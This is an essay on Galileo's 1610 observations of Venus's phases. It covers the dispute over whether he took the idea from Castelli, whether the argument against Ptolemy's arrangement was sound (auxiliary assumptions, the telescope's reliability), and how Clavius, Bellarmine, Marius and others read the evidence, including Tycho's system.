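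The semicircle that lasted for many days probably has a similar cause. An observer judges a half disk by whether the boundary between light and dark looks straight, and a good eye can make out details about one minute of arc across. At a magnification of 32, the bulge or hollow in that boundary would have been smaller than this from about 29 November to about 30 December, so Venus would have looked half-lit for about a month even through perfect lenses. The illuminated fraction kept falling throughout. In successive three-week steps from 4 September to 29 January it fell by about 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 13 and 17 percentage points, so it was falling faster as it passed one half than it had in the autumn.

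Galileo's figure for the growth of Venus is wrong if he meant the diameter, which slightly more than doubled between 1 October and 1 January. Even since May 1610, when Venus was on the far side of the Sun and hidden in its glare, the diameter had only tripled. The area of the disk had grown 4.6-fold since 1 October, so he may have written "diameter" when he meant area, or he may have guessed badly.

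### Which observation excluded which arrangement?

Venus's nearly round shape in the autumn ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement. On 1 October Venus was 80% lit, while Ptolemy's distances allow 36%. If Venus always stayed below the Sun, it could never be 50% lit, whatever its distance. A blurred image could hide the difference between 80% and 100%, but hardly the difference between a nearly round disk and a crescent.

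Later observations were less useful for this purpose because the two predictions were converging. They were 43% and 27% on 30 December, and 20% and 14% by 29 January. An astronomer who first turned a telescope on Venus in January would have seen a crescent that grew larger and thinner, much as Ptolemy's arrangement predicts. To rule that arrangement out, he would have had to wait for Venus to pass the Sun and fill out again in the morning sky.

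The horns ruled out the other old arrangement, in which Venus always stays above the Sun and is therefore always more than half-lit. Galileo reported them as just beginning on 30 December, when the hollow in the lit edge was barely large enough to see at a magnification of 32. They became unmistakable over the next few weeks. Their late appearance may be why he waited three weeks to solve his anagram. When he sent it on 11 December, Venus was still slightly more than half-lit, and he could not yet have seen it horned that autumn. By the time he gave the solution on 1 January, he had seen Venus both more than half-lit and horned.

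The half disk Galileo saw in between showed that the centre of Venus's path was near the Sun. It located that centre only to within about a tenth of the Sun's distance from Earth at best, because he could not have told a disk 45% or 55% lit from an exact half.

### Whose idea was it?

Galileo's observation of a round Venus counts most against Ptolemy but has the weakest documentary support. No known writing by Galileo from before 11 December mentions the phases, and his description of the round Venus dates from 30 December, more than three weeks after Castelli proposed the test.

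Rosen mentions a priest who used Castelli's letter to attack Galileo's reputation, and a rebuttal published in 1919 by Antonio Favaro, the editor of Galileo's collected works. The historian Richard Westfall revived the charge in 1985, arguing that Galileo took the idea from Castelli, began to observe Venus only when the letter reached him, and then claimed to have been watching since the autumn.

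The charge requires Castelli's letter to have arrived by 11 December. Westfall thought this easily possible. A year earlier, Stillman Drake, a biographer and translator of Galileo, had looked at other evidence about delivery times and put the chance close to zero. Drake also explained Galileo's hurry differently. A day or two before hearing from Castelli, Galileo had learned that Clavius and his assistants in Rome had seen the moons of Jupiter. He now had competitors with good telescopes, who might turn to Venus next. Drake thought that working out that Venus should have phases was easier than getting a telescope good enough to show them. Roger Ariew argued similarly in 1987 that the idea was already circulating and that Castelli's suggestion was no great insight.

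Another piece of evidence is Galileo's letter of 13 November explaining his Saturn anagram. He ended his news with the words *intorno agli altri pianeti non ci è novità alcuna*, where *intorno a* can mean "concerning" or "around". If he meant that he had nothing new to report concerning the other planets, he had apparently not yet noticed the phases, although by his later account he had been watching Venus for six weeks. Drake took him to mean that he had found nothing new around them, meaning no more moons. The context supports Drake, because Galileo had just joked that Jupiter now had a court and old Saturn two servants to help him walk. Even if he meant "concerning", the sentence proves little. Venus was still about two-thirds lit then, and Galileo had described it as round throughout this period, so he may have had no change of shape to report. He may also have been keeping quiet about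 an observation that he would soon hide in an anagram.

### Could he have invented the autumn observations?

Palmieri, in *Galileo Did Not Steal the Discovery of Venus’ Phases*, tried to settle the matter from the content of the letters. He reconstructed the appearance of Venus through the second half of 1610 and compared it with Galileo's description, in which the shape changes quickly from round to half and then hardly at all for some time. Palmieri argued that Galileo could not have guessed this after Castelli wrote to him. A Copernican could easily predict that Venus would have phases, but predicting how fast they would appear to change required a mathematical theory that Galileo did not have. By the time Castelli's letter could have arrived, Venus was already close to half-lit and the quick change was over, so Palmieri concluded that Galileo must have seen it happen.

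Blåsjö (2021), in *Galileo Could Have Simulated His Early Data on the Phases of Venus*, answered that Galileo could have used a physical model instead of a theory. He covered half of a white spherical lamp in black and placed it in a car park, 4.34 metres from a point representing the Sun, with the white half facing that point. Around the same point he marked a circle with a radius of 6 metres for the Earth's path, so that the two paths were in the correct proportion. To represent 18 December, he placed a camera on this circle where the lamp looked exactly half white. He then moved the lamp and the camera along their paths to represent intervals of 21 days, assuming that both planets move at constant speed, and photographed the lamp each time.

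The photographs closely match Venus's true appearances between September and January. Blåsjö considers them easily good enough to reproduce the uneven pace that Palmieri thought nobody could have guessed, and he estimates that Galileo could have done the whole thing in a few hours. Galileo could take the proportions and periods from Copernicus, and teachers had used half-lit balls since antiquity to explain the phases of the Moon. Peters had argued in Galileo's favour that the letters read like a record of things seen and not like the result of a calculation, but a description of a lamp-lit model would read that way too.

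Blåsjö's test shows that Galileo could have invented his description, but it is less clear that the description looks like the work of someone using a lamp. Viewed up close, a half-blackened ball set up to match Venus in October or November is visibly flattened on one side, and it changes a little more with each step. Galileo described a perfectly round Venus that became a semicircle within days. A blurred telescope could have given him that impression. He could also have written the description without observing Venus, by assuming that it is round when far from Earth and half-lit at its greatest apparent distance from the Sun. His mistakes count slightly against his having used a lamp, but they do not show that he was watching Venus in October.

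The long-lasting semicircle is weaker evidence than Palmieri supposed. He puts its duration at a month, which agrees with the estimate above for a magnification of 32. Even if Galileo had started on 11 December, he would have watched nineteen days of it by the time he wrote to Castelli, whom he told only that it had lasted many days. Under Westfall's account, Galileo would have had to invent only the round Venus and its quick change to a half disk, the two parts of his description that match the calculated shapes least well.

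Blåsjö also argues from Galileo's conduct elsewhere, and his closest parallel is Galileo's work on sunspots. In the 1610s Galileo believed that the spots cross the Sun in straight lines. The Jesuit Christoph Scheiner showed in 1630 that their paths curve in a way that changes over the year. Two years later, in the *Dialogue*, Galileo used the curves as an argument for Copernicus and claimed to have found them himself through many months of careful observation. One of his characters says that he understood the paths better by looking at a tilted globe from various angles. Blåsjö infers that Galileo could miss a simple argument for Copernicus for years, take it from somebody else and use a physical model to fill in what he had not observed. Evidence of such habits makes the charge about Venus more believable, but it does not show what Galileo did in October 1610.

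In his article, Blåsjö writes that none of this is evidence that Galileo actually fabricated the observations, only that he plausibly could have. But in his longer polemic, *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021), he thinks it very possible that Galileo stole the idea from Castelli. Both works rest on the same letters and the same lamp, so no additional evidence about Venus supports the stronger accusation. An observing note from October or November, or a reliable record of when Castelli's letter arrived, would settle the question.

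The case against Ptolemy does not depend on what Galileo saw or when he saw it. Venus was about 80% lit at the start of October 1610 whether or not he was looking, and anyone could check its shape in a later cycle. The Jesuit astronomers in Rome had confirmed the phases by the time Galileo visited them in March 1611, according to the Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*. Venus passed between the Earth and the Sun around the start of that month, and by the second week of May it was more than half-lit again, now in the morning sky. It then stayed gibbous for more than fourteen months, so any astronomer with a good telescope had time to see the shape that Ptolemy's arrangement rules out.

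## Was the inference against Ptolemy sound?

Galileo concluded from the shapes of Venus that the planet circles the Sun. To do so, he also had to assume that Venus has no light of its own, that light travels in straight lines, that his telescope showed the planet's true outline, and that he had considered every place its path could lie. Philosophers of science call such claims auxiliary assumptions. An astronomer who wanted to keep Ptolemy's arrangement could accept everything Galileo saw and reject one of these assumptions.

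### The argument in the *Dialogue*

Galileo spelled out his reasoning in the *Dialogue*, where Simplicio has to decide where to draw the path of Venus. Simplicio starts from observers' reports that Venus always stays near the Sun in the sky. It looks large and horned when it moves backward against the stars and approaches the Sun in the evening sky, and small and round when it moves forward and approaches the Sun in the morning sky.

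From these reports he rules out three possible circles for Venus. If the circle enclosed the Earth, Venus would sometimes stand opposite the Sun. If it lay below the Sun, Venus would never look round, and if it lay beyond the Sun, Venus would never look like a crescent. That leaves a circle around the Sun.

The geometry of epicycles below and above the Sun supports the last two exclusions. The first is less straightforward, because Ptolemy's Venus goes round the Earth on its deferent yet never stands opposite the Sun. Simplicio is thinking of a single circle, and his argument applies to Ptolemy only if that circle is the epicycle, whose centre stays in line with the Sun. On this reading the step is correct, because an epicycle wide enough to enclose the Earth would carry Venus to the point opposite the Sun.

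An argument by elimination also fails if the list of cases is incomplete. Ptolemy's list left out a path around the Sun, and Simplicio's could have a gap too, since none of his observations show that Venus must move on a circle.

The triangle of Sun, Venus and Earth avoids this difficulty because it gives the distance of Venus whatever path the planet follows. The shapes and elongations of 1610 put Venus 1.25 times as far away as the Sun on 1 October and 0.6 times as far on 30 December, which rules out any path that stays below the Sun.

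Venus is farther away than the Sun if its lit fraction exceeds a threshold that depends on its elongation e. When the two are equally distant from Earth, the triangle they form with Earth has two equal sides, so the phase angle is 90° − e/2 and the lit fraction is (1 + sin(e/2))/2. This threshold is 65% at 35° from the Sun and 68% at 41°. Galileo called Venus round even when it was only about 70% lit, so the word "round" is only just enough to place the planet beyond the Sun. He had more room for error against Ptolemy's epicycle, because any shape fuller than half contradicts it.

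A planet could drift out past the Sun's distance and return without ever passing behind the Sun, so showing that Venus crosses that distance does not prove that it goes round the Sun. Simplicio's premises rule this possibility out because they describe Venus near both conjunctions. It is small and round near one, so it passes behind the Sun, and large and horned near the other, so it passes in front. It swings out to the east of the Sun between the first conjunction and the second, and to the west afterwards. In 1610 Galileo had watched only the eastern swing, but by 1632 he and others had seen many complete cycles.

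### Does Venus have its own light?

Simplicio assumes that the Sun lights Venus. Riccioli, who went through the possible cases later in the seventeenth century, added a Venus that shines by its own light. Such a planet would always look round, so astronomers could not infer its position from its shape.

Astronomers had already used this possibility to defend Ptolemy, as Copernicus recounts in Book I, chapter 10 of *De revolutionibus*. Plato's followers held that the planets are dark bodies that shine with light received from the Sun. If Venus were below the Sun, they argued, it would reflect most of that light back up toward the Sun, as a new or waning Moon does, and would look halved or at least less than round. Nobody had seen this, so they placed Venus above the Sun. Ptolemy's followers replied that the planets are not opaque like the Moon, but either shine with their own light or absorb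 sunlight through their whole bodies.

Rosen names respectable authorities for both versions of this reply. Al-Bitruji argued that Mercury and Venus must have their own light, since we always see them shining near the Sun, where borrowed light would leave them crescent-shaped. (For Venus this doesn't follow, because he placed it above the Sun, where a Venus without its own light would always be more than half-lit.) Regiomontanus, the leading astronomer of the fifteenth century, preferred absorption. He thought sunlight penetrates Venus to its depths but cannot reach the centre of the denser Moon, so only the Moon appears as a crescent.

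The Platonists' prediction that Venus would look horned or halved depended on three claims: that Venus is below the Sun, that it is dark, and that the naked eye can make out its shape. The Platonists gave up the first claim and Ptolemy's followers gave up the second. Neither group rejected the third, which was false. Venus is at most about one minute of arc across, roughly the finest detail a good eye can see. Ptolemy's followers could have answered, correctly, that nobody should expect to see the horns with the naked eye.

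This is a case of holist underdetermination, in which a failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions behind it is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine made the problem famous. *Demystifying Underdetermination* (Laudan 1990) summarises their argument that scientists derive predictions only from whole groups of theories, starting conditions and assumptions about instruments. A wrong prediction therefore logically implies only that something in the group is false.

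In a letter of May 1612, published the next year in *Letters on Sunspots*, Galileo wrote that opponents of Copernicus could defend their position by claiming that Venus shines by its own light or that sunlight soaks through it. He added that Copernicus himself had been forced to accept one of the two, but Copernicus had only reported what Ptolemy's followers held and gave no opinion of his own about the light of Venus. Rosen traces Galileo's mistake to a single letter in the first edition of *On the Revolutions*, which printed *fatemur*, "we say", where Copernicus's manuscript has "they say". The second edition of 1566 corrected it to *fatentur*. Galileo owned both editions but relied on the first.

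Galileo also refused to let the Jesuit Scheiner, an ally on this point, treat the question as closed. Scheiner had looked for Venus as a dark spot on the Sun during a predicted conjunction and had found none. To argue from this, he had to rule out that Venus shone with its own light, which would hide it against the Sun. He appealed to experience, reason and the agreement of all mathematicians, ancient and modern. Galileo replied that there was no such agreement.

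The phases showed that Venus neither glows all over nor is filled throughout by sunlight, because a ball of either kind would look round from every side. The half disk of December was the first clear sign of this, and the crescent that followed made it unmistakable. By 30 December Galileo was writing to Clavius that the planets are dark in themselves and shine only when the Sun lights them.

A defender of Ptolemy might still have proposed that Venus stays below the Sun, with a crescent of reflected sunlight on one side and a glow of its own over the rest. In October, the glow would fill out the crescent and make the planet look round. But it would do the same in January, when Galileo expected thin horns and other observers could see them. To match the observations, the glow would have to fade during the autumn at exactly the rate that turns a round disk into a horned one.

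The argument against Ptolemy therefore needs both the nearly full phase and the crescent. Until Venus visibly lost its round shape, an astronomer could explain its roundness in October the way Ptolemy's followers had always explained why it looks round to the naked eye. The crescent showed that the side of Venus the Sun doesn't light is dark. After that, a nearly full disk could only mean that the Sun was lighting the side facing us, which cannot happen anywhere on an epicycle below the Sun.

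Galileo's least controversial assumption was that light travels in straight lines. Anyone can test it without a telescope, because the same geometry correctly predicts the Moon's changing shape throughout the month. Air bends light enough to make the setting Sun look flattened, but the effect is small once a planet is well above the horizon. Refraction could not make a crescent look nearly round, and it would not do so in October and then stop in January.

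### Could anyone trust the telescope?

Galileo knew the shape of Venus only through the telescope, an instrument hardly two years old, and some of his contemporaries would not accept what they saw in it. According to a 1611 letter from Paolo Gualdo to Galileo, the philosopher Cesare Cremonini complained that looking through the glasses made his head spin. *A Sharper Image* (2020) connects his dizziness with the blurry images of the first telescopes and notes that better lenses later removed such concerns.

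Paul Feyerabend, a twentieth-century philosopher who denied that science follows fixed rules, turned such doubts into a general objection. Günther sets it out and replies to it in *A Defence of Falsificationism against Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism*. To the naked eye, Venus changes little in brightness or apparent size, although in Copernicus's system its distance from Earth varies sixfold. Feyerabend argued that the evidence available before the telescope therefore refuted Copernicus. Galileo then assumed that the telescope, a new instrument that showed the planets varying as Copernicus required, was more reliable than the eye. Feyerabend regarded this assumption as ad hoc, meaning that it was introduced only to protect a theory from contrary evidence. He also pointed out that Galileo had drawn one of the Moon's craters too large, and concluded that Galileo won people over with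 rhetoric and propaganda.

The naked-eye evidence is a poor basis for the charge that Galileo trusted the telescope in order to save Copernicus's system. The missing changes in Venus's apparent size counted equally against Ptolemy, whose Venus varies about as much in distance, so the telescope removed the same difficulty for both systems. Galileo had to correct the eye only about the width of the disk, because the phases do keep Venus's brightness from changing much.

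Günther separates two questions that Feyerabend treats as one: what an observer sees through a telescope, and whether the telescope or the naked eye is the better guide. Astronomers could largely agree on the first once the early instruments had improved. They disputed the second, but both sides could state their assumptions openly and test them without first deciding whether the Earth moves.

Galileo offered such a test using Jupiter, which looks large and bright in full darkness but small at dawn. The planet cannot have shrunk overnight, so the eye must be enlarging bright points on a dark background, an effect Galileo called irradiation. The extra size disappears when the observer looks through a small hole in a sheet of paper. *Galileo between Jesuits* (2021) makes a similar comparison by simulating how Venus and the Moon looked from Kamchatka in November 2021. Venus is much smaller relative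 to the Moon through a telescope than it appears to the naked eye.

People could also point a telescope at a distant building, then walk up to it and check what they had seen. Feyerabend accepted that the telescope worked on Earth but doubted that this showed it worked on the sky. He had a point, since in the physics of the day the heavens were made of a different substance from the Earth. Kepler's theory of lenses made this difference less important, because his 1611 explanation of how the telescope bends light does not depend on where the rays come from. Feyerabend objected that the theory was false, since it implied that an object at the focus of a convex lens should look infinitely far away. Günther answers that Kepler's geometry describes the paths of rays, not how far away things seem.

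These replies show that Galileo had reasons to trust his telescope, but not that it gave the true shape of everything. When Galileo looked at stars through a good telescope with an opening of roughly 30 millimetres, he saw disks that he could measure and magnify, according to *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong* (2009). The disks were not real, because a star's light spreads out slightly as it passes through the opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disk. Other observers with similar instruments would have seen them too, so agreement between observers did not show that the disks were real. Günther concedes that people can reproduce an illusion, but replies that a critic should name an experiment that exposes it.

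Watching the Moon pass in front of a star can show whether the star's disk is real. *Galileo between Jesuits* explains that a false disk forms inside the telescope, so nothing outside can cut into it. When the Moon covers the star, the false disk disappears all at once, whereas a real one would disappear gradually. A planet 28 arcseconds across, the width of Venus at the end of December 1610, would take nearly a minute to disappear behind the Moon's edge.

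The same false spreading would not have made Ptolemy's Venus look round to Galileo. A lens 30 millimetres wide turns a point of light into a disk about 9 seconds of arc across, measured to its first dark ring, and the eye mostly sees the brighter middle half of this disk. On 1 October Venus was 13 seconds across. With Ptolemy's distances, it would have been a crescent 13 seconds long and less than 5 seconds thick. A blur of 4 or 5 seconds would have thickened the crescent to perhaps 6 or 7 seconds, so it would still have looked about twice as long as it was wide. The real Venus, 13 seconds by a little over 10, would have blurred into something nearly round, as Galileo described it. Blurring also cannot explain the horns he saw, because it rounds shapes off.

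A flaw in the glass would affect the image of every planet, so if it made Venus look horned, it should have done the same to Mars. But Simplicio remarks in the *Dialogue* that Mars always looks round. The horns should also have turned when the observer turned the tube. Instead, they point away from the Sun, in opposite directions in the evening and the morning.

Galileo mistook Saturn's ring for two companion bodies. Through his telescope he could see that Saturn was longer than it was wide, but not why. The case against Ptolemy requires only similarly coarse information, whether the disk of Venus is more or less than half-lit.

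### Which assumption should give way?

Günther writes the refutation as a short piece of logic. In a version for the phases, let P be the claim that Venus's epicycle lies below the Sun, L the claim that Venus gives off no light of its own, and T the claim that the telescope shows its shape. If light travels in straight lines, P, L and T together imply that no observer will see more than half of the disk lit. Observers do see more than half lit, so at least one of the three claims is false. If L and T have enough independent support, P must be rejected.

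The support for L comes from the horns, which are visible only through a telescope, so the case against Ptolemy depends more heavily on T than it appears from the list. Günther concedes that Galileo was less cautious than this logic requires. Galileo could have claimed only that Ptolemy was wrong if the telescope was reliable, but he asserted with great confidence both that the telescope was reliable and that Ptolemy was wrong.

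Quine maintained that a determined believer can hold on to any theory, using methods such as changing the meanings of words, revising the laws of logic, dismissing the evidence as a hallucination or adjusting other assumptions. Laudan replies that Quine has shown only that these moves are possible. To show that every theory is equally reasonable, Quine would have to show that the moves are reasonable too, and he never examines the standards by which scientists would judge them.

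In 1500, it was reasonable to say that Venus might have its own light. Nobody had good evidence to the contrary, and the idea could be tested with better eyesight because it implied that Venus should always look round, which the telescope showed to be false.

After 1611, a defender of Ptolemy could still have said that Venus stays below the Sun and that only one half of it glows. The planet would turn this half toward us and away again, showing the same phases at the same times as a dark ball circling the Sun. No observation of the planet's shape could contradict him, but nobody would have grounds to believe him. His only reason to expect those phases at those times would be that his opponents' theory predicted them. He also could not explain why the glowing half always seemed to face the Sun from a place where, on his own theory, Venus was not.

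### What fell, and what was left

*Galileo's Double Star* describes the phases as completely inconsistent with the Ptolemaic theory. This is true if the theory includes Ptolemy's arrangement of nested spheres. The phases show that Venus is sometimes nearer to Earth than the Sun is and sometimes farther away, so the shells of the two bodies must overlap, which the arrangement forbids. The calculation in which Mercury and Venus fill the space beneath the Sun also fails.

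The phases gave astronomers no reason to stop using Ptolemy's tables to calculate Venus's future positions, because the tables do not depend on how far away the epicycle is.

The epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn also survived, although the *Dialogue* passes over this quickly. Simplicio places these planets on circles around the Sun because their distances change and because Mars is never horned, but Ptolemy's arrangement has the same consequences. Each outer planet is on the near side of its epicycle when it is opposite the Sun, and it never comes below the Sun, where it could look horned. Salviati says Mars is almost eight times as far away at its farthest as at its nearest, and Ptolemy's ratio is seven to one. The changing distances count against Aristotle, who had every planet circle the Earth at a constant distance, but Ptolemy had abandoned that idea long before.

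Nor did the phases touch the claim that the Earth is at rest, which Tycho's system keeps while predicting the same phases as Copernicus's.

### Repair or replacement?

An astronomer could respond by moving the centre of Venus's epicycle onto the Sun. In the *Almagest*, this would be a small correction to Ptolemy's theory rather than an abandonment of it. It changes only a distance that the observed positions of Venus had never determined, and it explains, as Capella did, why the planet stays near the Sun. The corrected model could also be proved wrong, because it predicts that Venus will be half-lit at greatest elongation.

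In the *Planetary Hypotheses* the same change does far more damage. If the Sun stays at Ptolemy's mean distance of 1,210 Earth radii, the distances, in Earth radii, become roughly these:

| Body | Ptolemy's shell | With Venus circling the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | up to 64 | up to 64 |
| Mercury | 64 to 166 | around the Sun, inside Venus's path |
| Venus | 166 to 1,079 | 335 to 2,085 |
| Sun | 1,160 to 1,260 | 1,160 to 1,260 |
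| Mars | 1,260 to 8,820 | 2,085 to 14,600, if nothing overlaps |

A Ptolemaic astronomer could put the Sun, Venus and Mercury in one thick shell and push Mars, Jupiter and Saturn outward to make room, which would make the planetary system about two-thirds larger. But this would leave a gap of some 270 Earth radii above the Moon, and Ptolemy's shells were supposed to leave none. The astronomer could keep that rule only by moving the Sun in to about 230 Earth radii, less than a fifth of the distance Ptolemy had derived from eclipses.

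Moving the epicycle therefore repairs Ptolemy's mathematical astronomy but abandons his account of how the heavens fit together. The repair is easy because Ptolemy's model for Venus was independent of his models for the other planets, so an astronomer could move it without changing their predicted positions. Copernicus had complained about this lack of unity in his preface, where he compared his predecessors' astronomy to a figure whose hands, feet and head were each well drawn but did not belong to one body. Ptolemy had tried to join the models into one structure with his nested spheres, but the phases were incompatible with where that structure placed Venus.

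## What did astronomers conclude from the same observation?

Astronomers who accepted the phases of Venus still disagreed about how the heavens were arranged. Galileo counted the phases as evidence for Copernicus. Clavius confirmed them and asked astronomers to rearrange the heavenly spheres, but did not say how. Simon Marius, a court astronomer in Germany, and the Jesuit Riccioli held that Venus circled the Sun and that the Earth was at rest.

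### What Galileo added

Galileo wrote to Clavius on 30 December 1610 that Mercury, like Venus, "unquestionably" goes round the Sun, and that the Sun is "without any doubt the center" of the main revolutions of all the planets (Rosen's translation). He added that the true planetary system must differ from the one generally accepted.

The phases support only the claim about Venus. Galileo inferred Mercury's path by analogy, since Mercury also stays close to the Sun, within about 28 degrees. This was a reasonable guess, because Ptolemy had treated the two planets alike and had just turned out to be wrong about one of them. But Mercury could still have been moving on a small epicycle below the Sun. Galileo had seen nothing comparable through the telescope for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, because they look almost fully lit wherever their paths lie.

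A follower of Tycho could have agreed with all of this. Galileo's statement favours Copernicus only if the Earth is one of the planets, and he did not tell Clavius that it is. He had been bolder in the letter with the anagram, where he said the observation supported Copernicus. That news was going to Kepler, who believed that the Earth moves. Clavius did not believe this, so Galileo may have adapted each letter to its reader.

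### The system missing from the *Dialogue*

By 1632, when Galileo published the *Dialogue*, many astronomers were coming to prefer Tycho's system. The book compares what its title calls the two chief world systems, the Ptolemaic and the Copernican. Galileo often refers to Tycho and his work, but never examines Tycho's system as a third candidate. Nazé (2015), in *Structure de l'Univers*, remarks that Galileo carefully avoids it in the book, and that some would say this was because he had no real objection to it. In his letters, Galileo dismissed it as an unsatisfactory compromise.

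The omission matters most after Simplicio has drawn the planets on circles around the Sun. His drawing fits both Tycho's system, in which the Earth rests, and Copernicus's, in which the Sun does. Salviati argues from good order that the Earth moves. In the drawing it lies between Venus, which he says takes nine months to go round, and Mars, which takes two years, so it would be neater to give the Earth a yearly motion than to leave it at rest. But Tycho's system also had a body with a one-year period, the Sun, and no observation of Venus could show that the period belonged to the Earth instead. A reader who knew only the *Dialogue* would not learn that a leading astronomer had already published this arrangement with the Earth at rest.

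Galileo had two other arguments that bear directly on whether the Earth moves. He claimed that the Earth's daily and yearly motions combine to speed up and slow down each part of its surface, which makes the seas slosh in their basins and causes the tides. He also claimed that the curved paths of sunspots follow simply from the Earth's yearly orbit around a tilted Sun, whereas if the Earth were at rest, the Sun's axis would have to move in an implausibly complicated way.

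If either argument had worked, it would have counted against Tycho as well as Ptolemy, which may be why Galileo thought he could leave Tycho out. But his theory of the tides was wrong, and without a sound argument against both systems, his case against Ptolemy gave Tycho's followers no reason to change their minds.

### A prediction Copernicus never made

In the *Dialogue* Sagredo, the third speaker, exclaims how happy Copernicus would have been to see "this part" of his system confirmed. The wording is careful, since "this part" refers only to Venus's path round the Sun. Later writers were less careful. Rosen traces one story to lectures published in 1718 by John Keill, a professor of astronomy at Oxford. According to Keill, opponents told Copernicus that if he were right, Venus should have phases like the Moon's, and he answered that astronomers of a later age might find that it does.

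Robert Smith of Cambridge repeated the story in 1738, as did the French astronomers Jean-Sylvain Bailly in 1779 and Camille Flammarion in 1872. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had rejected it in 1847, after finding no trace of it in early biographies of Copernicus, the account of his system by his pupil Rheticus, or the collections of arguments by Kepler and Riccioli. Copernicus mentions the absence of phases only when he reports the old quarrel between Plato's followers and Ptolemy's, in which it counted against Ptolemy. Keill turned it into an objection to Copernicus, which the telescope then removed.

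The story presents the phases as a test between only Copernicus and his critics. In the passage Rosen quotes, Bailly describes how Venus would look in Ptolemy's system and then in Copernicus's, and ends with Copernicus's supposed prediction. He leaves out Tycho's system, although it predicts exactly the same phases as Copernicus's.

### Clavius and the Roman astronomers

The Jesuit mathematicians at the Collegio Romano, the order's college in Rome, took more than a year to give a public verdict on the discoveries Galileo began to announce in March 1610. *I Am Now the Starry Messenger*, a study of their reaction, suggests that they were inclined to accept his findings, but that strict rules for keeping the order united held them back. They also had to convince themselves that the telescope was reliable. Some were already observing with simple telescopes in the summer of 1610.

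Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a Jesuit and one of the most influential theologians in Rome, asked Clavius and his colleagues for a verdict. Clavius's *Corrispondenza* (1992), the modern edition of his letters, dates the request to 19 April 1611 and their joint answer to 24 April. The historian James Lattis, in the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers' *Clavius, Christoph* (2007), describes the answer as a strong endorsement of the accuracy of Galileo's observations, though not of his Copernican interpretation of them. On 18 May the college held a ceremony to celebrate the discoveries.

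The question mattered to the Jesuits for reasons beyond astronomy. *Jesuits and Galileo* (2017) explains that Catholic theology relied on Aristotle's philosophy, and Aristotle's physics was breaking down. A Jesuit who confirmed the phases of Venus was reporting what he had seen, but saying that the Earth moves would contradict both Aristotle and the usual reading of Scripture.

Clavius was 73 and had defended Ptolemy's cosmos for forty years in his commentary on the *Sphere*, a medieval introduction to astronomy. The commentary went through at least sixteen printings and was standard in Jesuit schools. In its last revision, which Lattis dates to 1611 in one article and 1612 in another, Clavius reported the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter. He told astronomers to consider how the heavenly spheres should be arranged to account for them. Lattis notes that this went further than the answer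 to Bellarmine, because Clavius admitted that astronomers had to reconsider the accepted planetary theories.

He did not say which spheres had to move. At the least, Venus could no longer have its own shell below the Sun's, and Jupiter's shell needed room for four bodies circling Jupiter rather than the Earth. The Earth could have stayed at rest under these changes. Clavius died in February 1612 without proposing an arrangement. According to Lattis's entry *Christopher Clavius* in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography (2008), he remained committed to the Ptolemaic cosmos.

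Clavius found Tycho's system incomprehensible as a description of reality, though it might seem the obvious alternative for him. He had known of Tycho's work for years. In January 1606 Giovanni Giacomo Staserio, a fellow Jesuit in Naples, suggested that he add some planetary theory to the next edition of the *Sphere*, especially now that he had seen Tycho's ideas. Clavius's commentary discusses several rivals to Ptolemy's system, but not Tycho's. One clear difficulty was that Tycho had given up the solid spheres.

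Clavius also had a logical reason not to treat the phases as proof of Copernicus's theory. Since 1581 his commentary had included an objection to the way Copernicus argued. A valid argument can reach a true conclusion from false premises. For example, if all fish have lungs and whales are fish, then whales have lungs. Correct predictions therefore do not prove that the Earth moves. Clavius added that such arguments work only because the person making them already knows the conclusion is true.

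That last complaint does not apply to the phases, because Castelli derived them from Copernicus's system before he knew what the telescope would show. But the main objection does apply. Copernicus and Tycho disagree about whether the Earth moves, so at least one of them is wrong, yet both predict the phases correctly. The same objection counts against Ptolemy. Clavius conceded that Copernicus's theory was as useful to astronomers as Ptolemy's, so by his own reasoning Ptolemy's successful predictions could not prove that the Earth is at rest. He relied instead on arguments from physics, Scripture and common sense.

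Bellarmine took a similar position in April 1615, in a letter to Paolo Foscarini, a friar who had defended Copernicus. *Galileo's Double Star* quotes him as saying that a true demonstration of the Earth's motion would oblige theologians to reconsider the passages of Scripture that seem to deny it, but he would not believe one existed until someone showed it to him. He wrote that explaining the planets' appearances by supposing that the Earth moves was different from showing that it does. The phases of Venus were the kind of evidence he had in mind, since a system with the Earth at rest could explain them equally well.

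### Simon Marius and the moons of Jupiter

Marius observed the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter himself and concluded that Tycho was right. Neuhäuser and Neuhäuser (2016) recount in *Sunspot numbers based on historic records in the 1610s* that he went to Prague in 1601 to study with Tycho and worked with Tycho's instruments, though Tycho was too ill to see him. He was court astronomer in Ansbach, near Nuremberg, from 1606 and began observing with a telescope in the summer of 1609.

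Marius first recorded Jupiter's moons on 29 December 1609, which was 8 January 1610 in the Gregorian calendar that Galileo used, one day after Galileo first saw them. Marius said he had already noticed them in November. Neuhäuser and Neuhäuser accept that he discovered them independently, and astronomers still use the names he suggested.

In *Mundus Iovialis* ("The World of Jupiter"), published in 1614, Marius used the moons as evidence about Jupiter's path. He found that their circuits are regular when timed as seen from the Sun, but irregular when timed as seen from the Earth. This is because the directions of Jupiter from the Earth and from the Sun can differ by up to 11 degrees. Callisto, the outermost of the four moons, takes 16.7 days to go round Jupiter, so it needs about twelve hours to cover 11 degrees. It can therefore pass behind Jupiter up to about twelve hours earlier or later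 as seen from the Earth than as seen from the Sun. For Io, the innermost, the difference is at most about 80 minutes.

Marius inferred that Jupiter circles the Sun. It does so in both Tycho's system and Copernicus's, so the inference hardly depended on which system was correct. Some Copernicans therefore claimed the same evidence for their side. Riccioli included their argument in his long list of reasons for and against a moving Earth, which the historian of astronomy Christopher Graney analyses in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011). Riccioli answered that Marius, if right, had shown only that the planets circle the Sun as the moons circle Jupiter.

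In Ptolemy's model, the line from the Earth to the centre of Jupiter's epicycle always points in the same direction as the line from the Sun to Jupiter in Copernicus's model. A follower of Ptolemy could therefore count the moons' circuits from that line and get the same regular timetable. Marius's result made the Sun a convenient point to count from. But it did not measure any distance, as the phases of Venus did, so it could not show what Jupiter was circling.

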